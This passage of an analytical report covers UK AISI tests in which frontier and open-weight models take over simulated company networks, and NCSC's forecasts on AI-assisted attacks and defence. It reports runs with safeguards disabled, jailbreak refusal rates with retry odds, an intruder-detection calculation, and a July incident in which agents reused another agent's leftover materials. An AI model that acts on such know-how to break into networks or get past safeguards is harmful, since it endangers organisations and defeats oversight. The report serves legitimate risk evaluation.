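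The error does not explain the difference between the models, because all three had the same advantage and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed. It also does not make Zero Energy easier to enter than The Last Ones, which gave the attacker network access by design. In the next version, AISI plans to test models separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold. Comparing the two scores would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

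Some of the network's defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least two months behind on updates. Many real companies are further behind, but a well-run one might not be.

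The network was smaller than most company networks, and it had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that the small size gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. Without users, the models had nobody to trick into giving them access, but there was also no employee who could notice something odd and report it. AISI calls a network with no cloud services unusual today, and a test without them cannot show how well a model would handle the systems that most organisations use to manage logins.

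The most important difference from a well-defended company was that no security team, human or AI, responded to alerts, though automated protection ran on the machines. AISI says the result does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much for long attacks. Suppose that defenders have a constant chance $d$ of noticing and stopping an intruder in any hour. The chance that the intruder is still active after $h$ hours is

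$$(1-d)^h$$

If $d$ is 5%, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would go unstopped 11% of the time. The figure is 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 76% for its fastest run. The 5% is only an illustration, and a faster model may also attract more attention each hour. Still, speed could matter a great deal against active defenders, although it made no difference to the success rates on Zero Energy.

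Testing hypotheses on somebody else's systems may have made the models easier to notice, because failed attempts often leave traces in logs. As on The Last Ones, though, the models had no reason to avoid detection.

### A floor, and a "Critical" rating

Most of these limits suggest that the models would do worse against a well-defended company than they did in the test. AISI also gives reasons they might do better, and calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human directing the model could all improve the result. The models also had no internet access, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

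Both views can be right because they concern different settings. The results set a floor on what the models can do in a setting like this one, where they have a foothold and face no active defenders. They could achieve less against a company with a good security team, which AISI did not test.

AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate the model's hacking ability as "Critical", the top tier of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. One criterion for that tier is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Zero Energy fits that description closely, except that the configuration error gave the models a head start.

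The two judgements may not be fully independent. OpenAI published the rating in its system card on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing, so it may already have known AISI's results. Still, AISI is a government body and reached the same conclusion using its own private test, which gives more reason to trust the rating than OpenAI's word alone.

The rating describes what the model can do without its safeguards, which AISI had disabled for all three models. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Approved security specialists can use a more permissive version through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and OpenAI still monitors that use.

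OpenAI's *path to astra* gives some idea of how much the public safeguards have improved. In the company's own tests, which use prompts designed to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by a factor of nearly five. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

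How much protection that offers depends on how attackers behave. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attack like those on Zero Energy takes many hours, and the safeguards could stop it at any point. OpenAI can also ban an account after a few suspicious requests. The figures come from OpenAI's own set of prompts, and people outside the company may find prompts that work better or worse.

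### NCSC's reading for real networks

NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A week earlier, NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

NCSC went further than AISI in applying the result to real organisations. It wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. It thought this applied particularly to organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections, or its own Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard.

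That is a weaker claim than "AI can probably break into British companies", because NCSC did not say how large the proportion was and put the possibility between "possible" and "likely". It also warned against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

The basic reasoning behind the claim is sound. If a model can take over a network that follows many good practices, one that neglects them should usually be easier for it to take over. The inference from the range to real networks is weaker, because the models started with a foothold in Zero Energy, and real networks are bigger and mostly use cloud services. A badly protected company could still be difficult in ways that the range was not, so "Possible – perhaps likely" seems about right.

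NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable. Detection helps only if somebody acts on the alert in time, and an organisation without the basic protections is also less likely to have a team that does. NCSC said any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now probably out of date, and asked organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and update the rest within hours.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

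On 8 December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on each of three new ranges, including Zero Energy. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November.

The easiest of the three is Doing Life, a small company network with baseline protections such as always-on antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, Doing Life Advanced. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

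"Comparable" is a fair description of these results, but they do not show that the two models are equally good. The 95% intervals on Doing Life are 11% to 60% for Kimi and 6% to 51% for Mythos 5, so either model could be well ahead of the other. Zero Energy is even less informative about their relative ability, because two models that never finish a range get the same score however much their abilities differ.

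Reports of the result have also confused attempts with networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) presents it under a heading about three of ten networks breached, but Kimi broke into only one network, in three of ten attempts.

Both models used the same scaffold and had no internet access. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it, in the form anyone can use. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are far more impressive, but an attacker would have to defeat OpenAI's safeguards to get the same help. Kimi's three successes on Doing Life may therefore be the more immediate concern for a company with only basic protections.

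*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost about the same, each successful takeover of Doing Life would cost around $140 at a 30% success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on a much harder network needs no such correction, because the model never failed.

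The recent jump probably came with the autumn generation of models. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, could not finish the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in the year, finished it every time. These results do not show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, because Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model and AISI has not reported a Zero Energy score for a newer one.

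### What Kimi's result does to the gap

In July AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5, or five months if measured to the release of Kimi's parameters. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

Open models have now made the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became available in November, at the end of the window that the July estimate implied, and the model matched a model from June rather than one from April.

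The estimate depends on which closed model represents the frontier. AISI treated Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June, but it based its match between Kimi and Mythos 5 on very few completed attacks. If Kimi is closer to Mythos Preview, it was six or seven months behind, which is still within the July range, at the longer end.

Open models can trail closed ones by a steady number of months and still be far less capable. In November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro first became available for anyone to download, the best closed model took over Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, while Kimi could not do it. Defenders with access to the closed model therefore had a temporary advantage.

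NCSC considers it likely that open models will reach a level comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months holds again, an open model could match it between mid-March and mid-June. NCSC's wider window is sensible because AISI bases its estimate on only a few open models, and the next one may not follow the pattern.

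## Test results beside attacks and defence in the world, autumn 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in November 2026 with the model's safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Meanwhile, real attackers were using other models against other targets. Only records of actual incidents can show whether the agencies' tests help predict such attacks, and by the end of the year those records were enough for a partial answer.

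If the tests do predict attacks, AI-assisted attacks should rise some time after attackers get hold of a capable model, which for most of them means an open-weight one. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts in July, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by the 27th, so a rise in the autumn would fit the test results better than one in the spring. The attacks should mostly exploit known kinds of weakness in poorly defended organisations, because models did best against those. They should also be easy to notice, since no range gave a model any reason to avoid detection. Software makers should be fixing more flaws too, because they can use much of the same skill.

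If such attacks stayed rare long after capable open models were released, test scores would be a poor guide to risk, even if they measured ability well.

### Attacks from June to November 2026

On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk in the coming months. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, AI was already making intrusions more efficient.

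Three months later, on 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an article for the news site The Record, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning. Nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that defenders had got access to the strongest models first, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing, or that the danger was smaller than the tests suggested. The evidence in September was not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

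Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts in early November had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. He warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

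Counts of exploited flaws are also an imperfect guide to the number of attacks. Suppose the number of known flaws doubles from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would double from 500 to 1,000, even though the share stayed the same. Attacks would not necessarily double, because an attacker can use one flaw against thousands of organisations or only against unimportant ones.

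The clearest evidence of a change came on 24 November, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The attackers used what NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are scaffolds designed for authorised security testing. The attackers ran these with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work inside the network.

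None of the weaknesses were new, and the agents used ordinary tools that any attacker could already get. Martin reports that NCSC thought the frameworks had an advantage over unaided humans because they worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run. The frameworks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though NCSC warned that future ones might not be.

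This matches the expectations well on timing, kind of weakness and noise. NCSC gave no number for the rise, so there is little basis for comparing its size. It also did not link the rise to particular models, so better frameworks may have mattered as much as better models.

The November warning is consistent with the absence of a general surge in attacks early that month. If existing attackers hand some of their work to an AI agent, AI-assisted attacks increase while the total number of attacks stays the same.

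### The annual figures

NCSC's annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, so it has no data on the rise that began in September. In that year NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

The year before, NCSC had counted 204 nationally significant attacks, up from 89, as Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports. The drop from 204 to 80 is probably not real. Horne told a conference in 2026 that the country was still handling about four such incidents a week, a rate roughly steady since October 2025, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the count would have reached 80 after 20 weeks, in January. NCSC seems to have changed its definition or counting method, so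 the two totals can't show whether serious attacks became more or less common.

Most successful attacks in the review used familiar methods. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. AISI's company ranges mostly skip this first stage, because the model starts with access to the network. They measure what an intruder could do once inside, and are weaker evidence about how many intruders will get in.

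### NCSC's forecasts to 2028

NCSC published a separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), alongside the review. It looks ahead to 2028. NCSC's analysts use the same fixed scale of probability terms as the British government's intelligence analysts, in which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

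| NCSC's forecast | Term used | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a force multiplier for attackers' skill | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
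| Attackers will use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology by 2028 | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |

The last of these comes from a parliamentary answer of 8 July. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes it from the ransomware forecast in the annual review. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a June account of a lecture by Horne, called the same kind of attack only "likely". NCSC may have raised its estimate within a few weeks, or the June wording may not have followed the scale.

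News reports both overstated and understated the NCSC's estimate of the probability. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will face" in its headline, which sounds certain, and "likely" in its summary, which is weaker than the NCSC's own term.

The ransomware forecast is also narrower than it sounds, because a single attack would fulfil it, even if the malware's AI component contributed little or the attack failed to interrupt any service. If no such attack occurred, NCSC could still have judged well, since one or two in ten "highly likely" forecasts should turn out wrong. A forecast of one event also does not indicate how much harm to expect in a typical year.

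In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale. The autumn's attacks looked much like this.

The forecasts are not an independent check on the breach tests. NCSC works closely with the rest of government and had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so AISI's results may well have influenced NCSC's analysts. The forecasts also draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic work, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight each source received.

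Such predictions are hard to check afterwards. In its assessment of the threat to 2025, NCSC said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Nationally significant attacks then rose from 89 to 204 a year, but the totals do not show how much of the increase, if any, came from AI.

### Why the comparison is hard

Suppose that there are $N$ attacks in a month, that a share $a$ of them use AI, and that investigators recognise a share $r$ of those. The number of known AI-assisted attacks is then

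$$C = N \times a \times r$$

If there were 1,000 attacks a month, 100 of them AI-assisted, and investigators recognised 10% of those, they would know of 10. If they then learned to spot the traces of a popular framework and recognised 30%, the count would triple to 30 with no increase in attacks. Better recognition could explain some of the rise since September, but nobody outside NCSC can say how much, because NCSC published neither its count nor its method.

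Investigators may recognise only a small share of AI-assisted attacks. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case in which the company could prove that an attacker had used AI only because the development framework was still on a device it could examine. In many other cases, AI leaves no trace in the data that security products collect. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove. Sophos sells protection and benefits from that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

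The fact that some attacks go undetected also affects the finding that AI-assisted attacks are noisy. Investigators are more likely to notice noisy attacks, so those would make up most of NCSC's records even if quieter ones were common.

The highest test scores are a poor guide to current attacks because access to the models that earned them is restricted. The public cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI tested it, and even the safeguarded version came out too late to explain a rise that began in September. Scores for open-weight models in the form that anyone can download should predict near-term attacks better. The illegal resellers make this difference somewhat less clear because they can also supply attackers with closed models, though presumably with most of the developer's safeguards still in place.

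Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI to write malware. Only 6.5% (54) had used it to help them move between machines inside a compromised network, which is much of what the ranges test. The figures cover only people Anthropic caught, and the period ended just before it announced Mythos Preview. Still, the figures suggest that few known misusers were then asking AI for the skill that success on a range measures.

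Attackers also need a reason to use a model. Someone with a stolen password may not need a frontier model, and a criminal who can profit from easy targets has little reason to pay for a long attempt on a hard one. According to EconoTimes, NCSC believed that about 75% of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers had links to state actors. States have their own staff and tools, so ability was probably not the main limit on many of those attacks.

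EconoTimes reports that figure for the 12 months to May 2026, but Computer Weekly reports it for January to May 2026, which would make the monthly rate 2.4 times as high.

Given these gaps, no one can convert a test score into an expected number of attacks. The autumn evidence supports using the tests more modestly, to indicate which kinds of attack will become easy to carry out and which organisations will be exposed to them. NCSC used AISI's results in roughly this way in December, when it judged that some poorly protected British networks were at risk.

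### The same skills in defence

Owners' tests of their own real systems are easier to interpret than attacks, because the owner knows which model ran and can check what it found. The best documented of these tests is AISI's search of its own research platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the models searched a staging copy that had the same defences as the original but held no real data. The team assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

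AISI used three approaches. A coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. The autonomous agent and the researcher's model both found an unplanned route to other users' data. The route required five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

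AISI compares the skill involved to what its ranges measure, so the result is direct evidence that range performance carries over to at least one working organisation's systems, which, unlike The Last Ones, had no attack route planted in them. However, the model started with insider access, and one platform cannot represent all others.

When the exercise tested detection, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced system identified some of its aggressive behaviour. This qualifies NCSC's point that AI-driven attacks are easy to detect, because detection depends on which systems the organisation has installed.

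The source-code review produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws and was the least reliable approach. It needed the least work to set up but ended up taking the most human time. An experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and code elsewhere already handled others.

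The British government has reported a much larger search, Project Dromos, which began as a four-week pilot using frontier models to look for weaknesses in government networks. Martin, citing the annual review, reports that the government then extended the project to live systems and found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities".

The word "potential" matters here, given AISI's experience. The total does not show how many issues were false alarms, how many were serious, how many had the same underlying cause, how many the departments have fixed, or how many a conventional scanner would have found. False alarms also take time to check. At an hour each, 500 reports would take one engineer about three months, whether 400 of the issues were real or only 40. Dromos is good evidence that models can find real weaknesses in government systems, but the total does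 not measure how much safer those systems have become.

Finding weaknesses is also the part of defence that most resembles attack. David Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can (NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026)). An attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, which suits automation, and a failed attempt may have few consequences. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and a wrong move, such as a patch that takes down remote access, can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action.

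Chismon's argument also helps to explain why the government tests focus more on attack than defence. Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because they have a clear signal of success, so a test of attack is much easier to build than a test of defence. Attack scores can rise for years without anyone having a comparable figure for how much AI helps defenders.

NCSC's annual review is more optimistic about the long run. It expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" if they invest in using it, because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. The two views are compatible if attackers benefit first. The government is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, although Chismon does not think organisations can rely on such agents yet.

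Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at Surrey University, told The Guardian that if defenders cannot get the advanced tools, "the bad guys will beat them to it", according to EconoTimes. A developer that restricts a strong model therefore has to keep it from attackers without keeping it from most of the people who need it for repairs.

### What outside researchers want tests to cover

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has evidence that results about human users can go out of date quickly. An earlier RAND study tested whether chatbots from August 2025 helped people solve hacking puzzles. The benefit was not statistically significant. Participants struggled even with eight hours and AI assistance, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles.

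In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

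The new experiment did not compare groups of participants, so it is not a second uplift study. But when the agent does nearly all the work, the user's skill matters less, and an automated score is closer to what a novice could achieve. Sperisen and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled people could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". NCSC's account in November is consistent with that, although it does not describe how skilled the attackers were.

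The researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's earlier work on a target. AISI saw something similar in its July incident, when later agents used materials that an earlier one had left in public. Testers who reset a range before every run cannot measure how much easier a half-repaired system is to attack again.

Sperisen and colleagues think hacking puzzles may be close to saturation and want tests to include active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They add that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders. Tests with live defenders would be much more complex and expensive, and a model's score would depend partly on how good the defenders were.
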